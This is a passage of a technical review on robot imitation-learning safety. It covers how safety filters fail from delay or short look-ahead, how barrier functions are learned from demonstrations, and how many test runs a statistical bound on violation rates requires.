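The researchers blame the delay. When they simulated the drone without any delay, starting from the moment the filter intervened, it avoided the obstacles and completed the task. Similarly, if the wheeled robot's steering responds 0.1 seconds late, and the filter waits until the robot is 1 metre from the wall, the robot starts turning at 90 centimetres and hits the wall. The engineer could include the delay in the model or add a margin, but has to know about it first.

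The same approximate model was good enough for choosing disturbances during data collection, and the resulting policy had no collisions in five flights in each of four layouts. A small error in the model can cause a filter to let the drone crash, but a disturbance chosen with the same error still produces a useful recovery. The 20 flights are weak evidence, though, since a policy that collides in 10% of flights would complete all 20 without a collision about one time in eight.

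Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, address errors in the model directly. They train the policy with TaSIL, which also matches the expert's slopes, and add a fast adaptive controller that corrects for unexpected motion. The controller adds its correction all the time, so it is not a filter that takes over near danger. The design splits the robot's deviation from the expert's path into two parts:

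total deviation ≤ deviation due to policy errors + deviation due to model errors and disturbances.

The adaptive controller limits the second part without any training data. Demonstrations still matter for the first part and for learning the motion model. Gahlawat and colleagues assume this model is accurate only along the expert's recorded paths. They also assume that engineers know an upper limit on the unknown part of the motion, and that runs under the expert's control converge at a known rate when they start in different states. The unknown part can depend on time and the current state, so a delay in carrying out commands does not fit directly.

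Their target is a limit ρ on the average deviation at every moment of the run, which is weaker than a limit on collisions. If ρ is 1 centimetre and the expert keeps 10 centimetres from every obstacle, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance that the robot has used up this margin at any given moment is at most 10%. The chance that this happens at some point in the run can be higher.

### When the filter intervenes too late

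Qiu and colleagues gave their simulated race car a safety filter that simulated the next 50 steps and handed control to a planner if it predicted a collision. The filter reduced collisions for both policies they tested. But the policy trained on demonstrations with adversarial disturbances collided less without the filter than the behavior cloning policy did with it. They explain that the filter could do little once the policy had pointed the car at the edge of the track at high speed.

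The filter predicted only 50 steps ahead, which probably contributed to its failures. In the paper's other calculations for this car, 100 steps last one second, so 50 steps would last half a second. At 20 metres per second, the highest speed the policy can command, the car covers 10 metres in that time. Even with brakes as good as a road car's, it would need about 20 metres to stop, so braking could be too late by the time the filter predicted a collision.

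Jung and colleagues' filter avoids this problem by blocking any action that would leave the robot without a way to stop. A similar rule would have slowed the race car earlier. The racing result therefore shows that recovery data can help more than a filter that doesn't look far enough ahead, but it doesn't show that such data would help more than a good filter.

### What a filter costs in task success

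RAIL provides the clearest numbers for manipulation. A simulated arm had to pick up a can from a cluttered table and place it in a bin. Jung and colleagues used 184 safe demonstrations to train a diffusion policy and ACT, a transformer policy that predicts chunks of actions. They trained each policy five times and tested it with 50 rollouts per training run.

| Policy | Completed the task | Completed it without a violation | Share of steps with a collision | Average steps |
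|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 27.2% | 723 |
| Diffusion policy with filter | 68% | 68% | 0% | 1,385 |
| ACT | 74% | 62% | 35.4% | 1,435 |
| ACT with filter | 58% | 58% | 0% | 1,294 |

The 27.2% is a share of steps, so it can't be compared with the collision rates of other studies. For the unfiltered diffusion policy, between 20% and 42% of runs must have had a violation, because 20% were unsafe successes and another 22% were failures that may or may not have been safe. The two measures were much further apart in the maze, where only 5.2% of steps involved a collision but 85% of runs broke a safety rule. The researchers deliberately made that test hard by training on data that included collisions.

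Many of the unfiltered successes relied on pushing the clutter aside. With the filter, the diffusion policy completed fewer tasks overall but more of them safely, and it took almost twice as long because the filter kept rejecting its plans. ACT completed slightly fewer tasks safely with the filter, though a difference of four percentage points could be due to chance.

Jung and colleagues also compared eight versions of each policy with different settings. The filter's effect on the rate of safe completion ranged from −18 to +16 percentage points. For both kinds of policy, the average change was better when the robot carried out 8 actions at a time than when it carried out 16. This is probably because the filter rejects a whole chunk of actions if any of them is unsafe, so longer chunks waste more safe actions. An engineer who uses chunking to stop errors from growing may have to accept more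 interruptions from the filter.

The zeros in the collision column come from a simulator in which the filter had access to the true positions and physical properties of all objects. The researchers also had to specify which contacts were acceptable. The gripper has to touch the can, but the can must not touch anything else while the arm is carrying it. These rules are part of the failure set and change from one phase of the task to the next.

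One part of this filter does depend on the demonstrations. It calculates the space the arm sweeps through from an upper limit on each joint's acceleration. Jung and colleagues took this limit from the demonstration data and added a small allowance. If the demonstrators moved gently and the policy later jerks the arm, the arm could leave the space the filter has checked. Using the motor's physical limit instead would remove this dependence but make the filter more cautious.

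They also tested the filter on a real arm carrying an object past wine glasses, using a policy trained on 75 demonstrations. They report that the filtered policy was safe and the unfiltered one was not, but give no rates. The filter assumed that obstacles stay still, but each round of planning took about 0.42 seconds, during which a hand moving at 1 metre per second would travel about 42 centimetres.

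### Learning the barrier function from people

Engineers can't easily specify how close a cup of coffee may come to someone's arm, especially since people disagree about it. Yang and colleagues' method, SECURE, therefore learns the barrier function from demonstrations. Ordinary demonstrations supply the safe states. To provide data for the other side of the boundary without anyone getting hurt, people demonstrate nearly dangerous states, for example by moving an arm close to a stationary robot that is holding the cup.

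A neural network h then learns to separate the two sets by minimising

Σ max(−h(s), 0) over safe states + Σ max(h(s), 0) over nearly dangerous states.

At runtime, the filter samples a batch of actions from the policy and keeps those that satisfy the barrier inequality. It averages the kept actions to stay close to the policy's behavior, then checks the average against the same inequality. If the average fails, the filter uses the kept action nearest to it.

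In a simulated driving task called demolition derby, the rate of dangerous cases was 3.3% and the success rate was 52.3%. Training the policy and the barrier function together gave rates of 77.7% and 32.3%. On a real arm that cuts food with a knife, Yang and colleagues report no violations and a 12.5% improvement in task completion over conventional methods. Filtering with a learned function can clearly help a lot, but a valid barrier function and a correct motion model would have prevented the remaining 3.3% of dangerous cases in the driving task.

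Two weaknesses in the method could explain such failures. First, the nearly dangerous states that people demonstrate must completely surround the dangerous ones, because the robot can enter through any gap. Second, the training loss ignores how the robot moves, so a function can separate safe from unsafe states perfectly and still leave the robot without an acceptable action, as in the example with the distance to the wall.

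### How densely the data must cover the states

A barrier function gives a guarantee only if its conditions hold in every relevant state, but training can check them only at samples. One way to cover the states in between is to limit how steeply the function can change. If the quantity in a condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the condition holds with a margin of γ at every sample, then the condition also holds at every state within γ/L of a sample. The guarantee therefore requires every relevant state to have a sample that close.

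In one test, Yang and colleagues simulated a robot moving on a plane, with a state made up of two coordinates and two velocities. They trained a barrier function on 800 safe and 800 unsafe states, labelled with a barrier function known to be correct, and checked it on a grid of 9 million states spaced 0.1 apart. In four dimensions, the centre of a grid cell is exactly one grid spacing from the nearest grid point. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.1, a guarantee would therefore require a grid as fine as their test grid. Their 1,600 training states, spread out evenly, would be about 0.87 apart and would need a margin of the same size.

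This calculation gives the number of samples needed to prove that a learned function is correct. The function may well be correct with far fewer, but the engineer can't be sure. Sampling is most important near the boundary of the safe set, where the inequality restricts the robot's actions. Careful demonstrators avoid those states, so a barrier function learned from ordinary demonstrations has the same gaps as a policy learned from them.

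Each additional dimension makes the problem worse. Halving the spacing between samples takes 16 times as many samples for a state with four dimensions and 32 times as many for one with five. Robey and colleagues (2020) published a method for learning barrier functions from expert demonstrations, but Ahmed and Begum (2026) note in *TAIL-Safe* that such methods do not scale to camera images.

### A filter trained on simulated failures

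Ahmed and Begum give up the formal guarantee and learn from failures instead. By "safe" they mean that the robot will complete its task, so their results concern task failure and don't show how often the arm hits anything. Their method scores each state and action by whether the camera can see the object, whether the image resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network combines these into a score h, and a second network learns

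Q(now) = min( h(now), 0.99 · Q(next step) ).

The minimum carries a later failure back to the steps that lead to it, as in the calculation of V. A negative Q means the policy will probably fail from here. The filter then makes small changes to the action in the direction that raises Q fastest, and stops after ten attempts if Q is still negative.

On a real arm that picks up sweets, the policy succeeded in 25% of runs without the filter and in all 50 with it. In a second task, the filter raised the success rate from 20% to 100%. The 25% can't be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes in 50 runs, but the improvement is too large for this to matter. The improvement applies only to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. Outside that range, the Q values are unreliable.

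Ahmed and Begum also tested a popular warning signal that needs no failure data. They trained five policies on the same demonstrations and treated disagreement between them as a sign of danger. Given one safe and one unsafe state, this method identified the unsafe one 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the five policies tended to make the same mistake. A learned barrier function identified the unsafe state 98.7% of the time, but its value was nearly constant across the unsafe region, so it gave little indication of how to recover. It corrected only 6.9% of unsafe actions, compared with 100% for Q. That comparison favours Q, their own method, because they also used Q to judge whether an action had become safe.

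The policy learned each task from 45 demonstrations. The filter needed about 500 additional runs per task, about eleven times as many, and roughly 40% of them were failures. Ahmed and Begum collected these runs in two hours of computing, with no human effort, using a simulated copy of the scene built from 100 photographs. The simulation does not reproduce contact accurately, and it had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

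## How much testing does a safety guarantee need?

Better demonstrations and a safety filter can both lower a robot's violation rate, but the engineer still has to measure that rate with test runs, which don't themselves make the policy safer. Demonstrations can't be used to measure it because the expert was in control when they were recorded. A policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations may be very safe, but 5 test runs would provide almost no evidence of that.

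### How many clean runs a claim takes

Suppose a policy causes a violation in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n test runs all end without a violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a robot policy completes n independent test runs without a safety violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate per run is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A policy with a higher violation rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs with no violations. For more than about 20 runs, the bound is close to 3/n.

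| Runs, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Some researchers instead report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends. As *Physical AI* notes, 20 successes in 20 runs then give a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, so up to 16.8% of runs could fail.

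If runs are independent, 299 of them without a violation give 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a robot that does 20 runs a day would have a violation every five days on average.

A policy also needs a true violation rate well below 1% to pass such a test reliably. At 0.2%, it would get through 299 runs without a violation only 55% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a rate of about 0.035%.

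If the test allows some violations, the upper bound is the largest rate q at which there is still at least a 5% chance of seeing as few violations as were observed, or fewer. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) uses this exact binomial bound to decide whether a candidate policy passes verification. Showing a rate below 1% takes 473 runs if one of them has a violation, and 628 if two do.

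The engineer has to choose between these plans before testing. Suppose she plans 299 runs, sees one violation and adds 174 more to reach 473. A policy with a true violation rate of exactly 1% would pass this improvised test about 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

Testing several policies also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If ten policies all have a violation rate of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 299 runs without a violation. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* corrects for this by making each test stricter. For 95% confidence overall, each of the ten policies would need 525 clean runs.

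### What the drone flights established

The SAFE-GIL policy of Ciftci and colleagues flew a drone 20 times without a collision, five times in each of four obstacle layouts. Those 20 flights give an upper bound of 14% on the average collision rate across the layouts. The rate for any single layout could still be as high as 45%, because each was tested only five times.

The flights are much better evidence that SAFE-GIL was safer than behavior cloning, which collided in 11 of its 20 flights. If the two policies were equally safe, the chance that all 11 collisions would happen under the same policy is about 0.015%. So 20 flights can be enough to rank two policies when the gap is this large, but they are far too few to show that the better one is safe.

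The drone comparison by Qiu and colleagues, with 9 successes in 12 flights against 3 in 12, is less clear-cut. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 12 successes in 24 flights as given and asks how often chance alone would split them this unevenly. The probability that one particular policy gets exactly 9 of the successes is

C(12, 9) · C(12, 3) / C(24, 12) = 48,400 / 2,704,156 ≈ 1.8%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more extreme splits gives just under 2%, and allowing for a gap in either direction doubles this to 3.9%. The evidence for a difference is therefore moderate. If the better policy's three failures were all collisions, its collision rate could be as high as 53%.

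The 12 starting positions were equally spaced rather than chosen at random, so strictly speaking these figures apply only to those positions. Some positions are harder than others, so a test that compared the policies at each position might also be more sensitive.

Detecting smaller differences between policies takes many more runs. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 runs per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the same formula, distinguishing violation rates of 1% and 2% takes about 2,300 runs per policy.

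### Stopping a comparison early

An engineer comparing two policies rarely knows in advance how large the gap is, so it's tempting to check the results after every few runs and stop once they look significant. With an ordinary test, each check is another opportunity for a false result. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a test called STEP that allows a check after every pair of runs:

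1. Before testing, the engineer chooses an acceptable chance of a false verdict, such as 5%, and a maximum number of runs per policy.
2. For each number of runs, a computer lists every possible pair of success counts and marks those at which the test should stop. It marks as many as it can while keeping the chance that two equally good policies reach one of them within a limit. The limit rises by the same amount at each step until it reaches 5%.
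3. The engineer runs each policy once, looks up the two counts, and either stops or runs each policy again.
4. If the maximum is reached without a verdict, the test is inconclusive.

| Comparison | Success rates | Maximum runs per policy | Runs per policy until a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, real arm | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill, real arm | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
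| Putting a carrot on a plate, real arm | 68% and 76% | 100 | no verdict |
| Stacking cubes, simulation | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

STEP would have saved 31 of the 50 runs per policy for the towel and 42 for the spill. Part of this saving is because detecting such large gaps didn't require 50 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs, planned for the towel task's exact gap, would need about 23 runs per policy for an 80% chance of detecting it. STEP's main advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to know the gap beforehand.

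Snyder and colleagues also report that STEP saves up to 32% of runs compared with an earlier sequential test. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy and the earlier test needed 578. For the carrot task, they estimate that reaching a verdict could take up to about 500 runs, roughly ten times the usual number in the field.

The cube task is the closest to a comparison of violation rates, because both success rates are near zero. Even a gap of three percentage points took 225 runs per policy to detect, with a stricter limit of 1% on false verdicts. The method needs only a yes-or-no outcome, so it would work equally well if success meant avoiding a violation. It assumes that runs are independent and that conditions stay the same throughout. It only ranks the policies, so a policy that collides in 20% of runs can quickly be judged better than one that collides in 60%.

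### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are cheap, but a simulator may be systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure this bias with a small number of real runs. They repeat each real test in simulation with the same object and starting position, then run many more simulations. The estimate is

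average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs + average simulated score.

If the policy scores 0.70 on average in simulation, and the real robot scores 0.05 lower than the simulated one in the paired tests, SureSim estimates that the real robot's average score is 0.65. It also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for a finite number of runs.

Researchers first tested a diffusion policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate by running it on a real robot with 60 other objects. Adding simulated tests with 700 more objects reduced the width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Real tests alone would have needed about 80 objects to reach that width. Each object's real score was an average over five runs, so simulation saved about 100 of 400 real runs, or a quarter. For a second policy, π0, the saving was just over 20%.

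These savings depend on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first policy and 0.59 for the second. When Badithela and colleagues left out the hardest starting position for π0, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulations saved nothing. Simulation helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real score. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5.

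The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated tests use objects drawn independently from the same distribution. The real objects came from a collection of about 120, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulated ones came from a public library of 3D models. Badithela and colleagues removed models unlike anything in the real collection, but they acknowledge that the match is approximate.

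They measured partial credit for picking up and placing objects, and the method would save much less when the aim is to show that collisions are rare. The real collision rate can't exceed

simulated collision rate + rate of runs in which only the real robot collides.

A robot's real collision rate is at most its collision rate in simulation plus the rate at which it collides in a real run but not in the matching simulation. Millions of simulations can estimate the first rate precisely, but only paired real runs provide evidence about the second. After 60 pairs without such a disagreement, the second rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at 95% confidence. Without further assumptions about the simulator, showing at the same confidence that the real collision rate is below 1% therefore still takes about 299 real runs without a collision.

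### Guarantees calculated from training environments

Held-out test runs are the simplest evidence, but researchers can also calculate a guarantee from the environments in which a policy trained. A policy can fit those environments too closely, so it may perform better there than in new ones. PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") corrects for this with a penalty that depends on how much training changed the policy.

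Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, applied this theory to imitation. They first use demonstrations to train a network whose behaviour depends on a few random numbers, so that each draw of the numbers gives a slightly different policy. The initial distribution of these numbers, P₀, is called the prior. The policies then practise in m new simulated environments, and the training shifts the distribution to P, which favours the draws that work well. If each run has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

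expected cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as P moves away from P₀. At 99% confidence, the penalty is at least 9.2 percentage points with 500 environments and 4.8 with 2,000, even if P equals P₀. Ren and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula for their final results. The table compares those results with the success rates they measured in new simulated environments.

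| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% |
| Pushing boxes, easier version | 500 | 86.1% | 92.9% |
| | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% |
| | 2,000 | 90.4% | 94.5% |
| Pushing boxes, harder version | 500 | 75.4% | 86.3% |
| | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% |
| | 2,000 | 81.0% | 86.4% |
| Driving past furniture | 500 | 72.3% | 79.1% |
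| | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% |

In the harder pushing task, the policy barely improved with more environments, but the gap between the guarantee and the measured rate halved from 10.9 to 5.4 percentage points. A penalty proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of environments, would also halve when m quadruples.

The driving task relates most directly to safety, because a run succeeds only if the robot reaches its target without hitting the furniture or a wall. The 74.1% success guarantee therefore also limits collisions to at most 25.9% of runs. An engineer could get a separate bound for collisions by scoring each run 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise.

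The formula does not include the number of demonstrations, and Ren and colleagues used only 200 to 300 per task. The demonstrations matter because they shape the prior, and a good prior needs less adjustment. The guarantee comes from the m environments, which had to be simulated in these experiments because the policies fail often during training.

On a real arm, the mug policy succeeded in 25, 25 and 24 of 25 attempts in three sets of tests. The easier pushing policy had a guarantee of 88.8% success in new simulated environments, which did not extend to the real arm. There it succeeded in 12, 13 and 14 of 15 attempts, so two of the three sets fell below 88.8%. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and differences in the arm's motion were responsible. Chance is also a plausible explanation, since a policy that succeeds 88.8% of the time would succeed in 12 or fewer of 15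 attempts about 23% of the time.

Guaranteeing a very low violation rate takes more data with the theory than with a failure-free test. Even if the policy never fails in training and P stays equal to P₀, the tighter formula needs about 700 environments for a 1% bound at 95% confidence, compared with 299 test runs without a failure. But unlike test runs, those environments can also be used to improve the policy.

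More recent work has extended the theory without producing a collision guarantee for imitation policies. *PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to diffusion policies and reports higher success rates, particularly with few demonstrations. The paper's bound limits the error in removing noise from recorded actions, so covariate shift can still take the robot into states the bound does not cover. The method also multiplies the KL term by a small factor, 0.0001 in one task, which helps training but means the quantity it minimises is no longer a valid bound.

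*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) presents a bound that allows for dependence between successive steps of a run. The bound depends on how quickly the influence of earlier states fades. It gives informative guarantees for policies trained by reinforcement learning, but again these are not bounds on collisions.

### When the guarantee no longer applies

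All these guarantees apply only to runs under the same conditions as the test, and a small change in conditions can greatly affect the success rate. In Snyder and colleagues' spill experiment, the same policy succeeded in 80% of runs with a white towel and a short blue mug like those in training, but in only 28% with a checkered towel and a taller mug. A bound based only on tests in the first setting would have been valid there but useless for the second.

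When runs depend on each other, a test provides less evidence than the number of runs suggests. *Physical AI* warns that robot tests often share a setup or an operator, or follow one another without a break. Suppose an engineer records 300 clean runs by testing 30 floor layouts 10 times each. If the layout alone decides whether the robot collides, she has only 30 independent results, and the bound on the collision rate is 9.5% instead of 1%. Testing 300 layouts once each would avoid this. Guarantees based on a motion model can have a similar requirement. The guarantee in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) requires independent samples of the disturbances.

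Retraining after the test produces a new policy that has not been tested. The proof of the statistical guarantee in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) assumes that the policy is fixed before the test episodes are drawn. If an engineer adds demonstrations to correct the one collision she saw and then repeats only that run, success there is weak evidence of how the new policy will behave in other episodes. PAC-Bayes bounds allow training on the environments used to compute them, but the prior must not depend on those environments. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) emphasises that how the data were generated is central to whether such a guarantee means anything.

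A yes-or-no count also gives a scraped table leg the same weight as a broken finger. Counting serious violations separately helps, but 299 runs without one still allow a rate of up to 1%, which may be far too high for an injury. The engineer could instead give each run a damage score between 0 and 1 and bound the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* uses for its own measures. A margin of error of 0.01 at 95% confidence then takes about 15,000 runs. Tighter bounds need fewer runs when most scores are near zero, but a low average can still include a rare severe accident.

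### Dividing 40 robot hours

Suppose an engineer has a robot for 40 hours and each demonstration or test run takes two minutes, including the reset, so she can do 1,200 runs in total. She wants to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. Suppose also that the true rate is 1% after 100 demonstrations and falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of demonstrations.

If she records 1,180 demonstrations and tests the policy 20 times, its true violation rate will be about 0.29%, but she can claim only that it is below 14%. The table shows plans that can support the 1% claim.

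| Demonstrations | Test runs | Violations allowed | True violation rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901 | 299 | 0 | 0.33% | 37% |
| 727 | 473 | 1 | 0.37% | 48% |
| 572 | 628 | 2 | 0.42% | 51% |
| 427 | 773 | 3 | 0.48% | 49% |
| 287 | 913 | 4 | 0.59% | 37% |

The best of these plans spends slightly more than half the time on testing. It produces a somewhat less safe policy than the first plan but is more likely to prove that the policy meets the target. It still fails to prove this about half the time, even though the policy's true violation rate is less than half the limit.

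The kind of demonstrations she records could matter more than the number. If recovery data halved the violation rate at 572 demonstrations, the chance of passing would rise from 51% to 85%. If the violation rate had already stopped falling, more ordinary demonstrations would only take time away from testing.

In practice she doesn't know the curve, so she can't find the best plan exactly. She could use simulation to estimate the curve roughly and catch obvious failures before using any robot hours. Her budget is too small for a target of 0.1%, because the 2,995 clean runs required would take almost 100 hours.

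If the policy fails the 628-run test, the recorded violations show her where it needs more demonstrations. The retrained policy then needs a new test, which would take another 21 hours.
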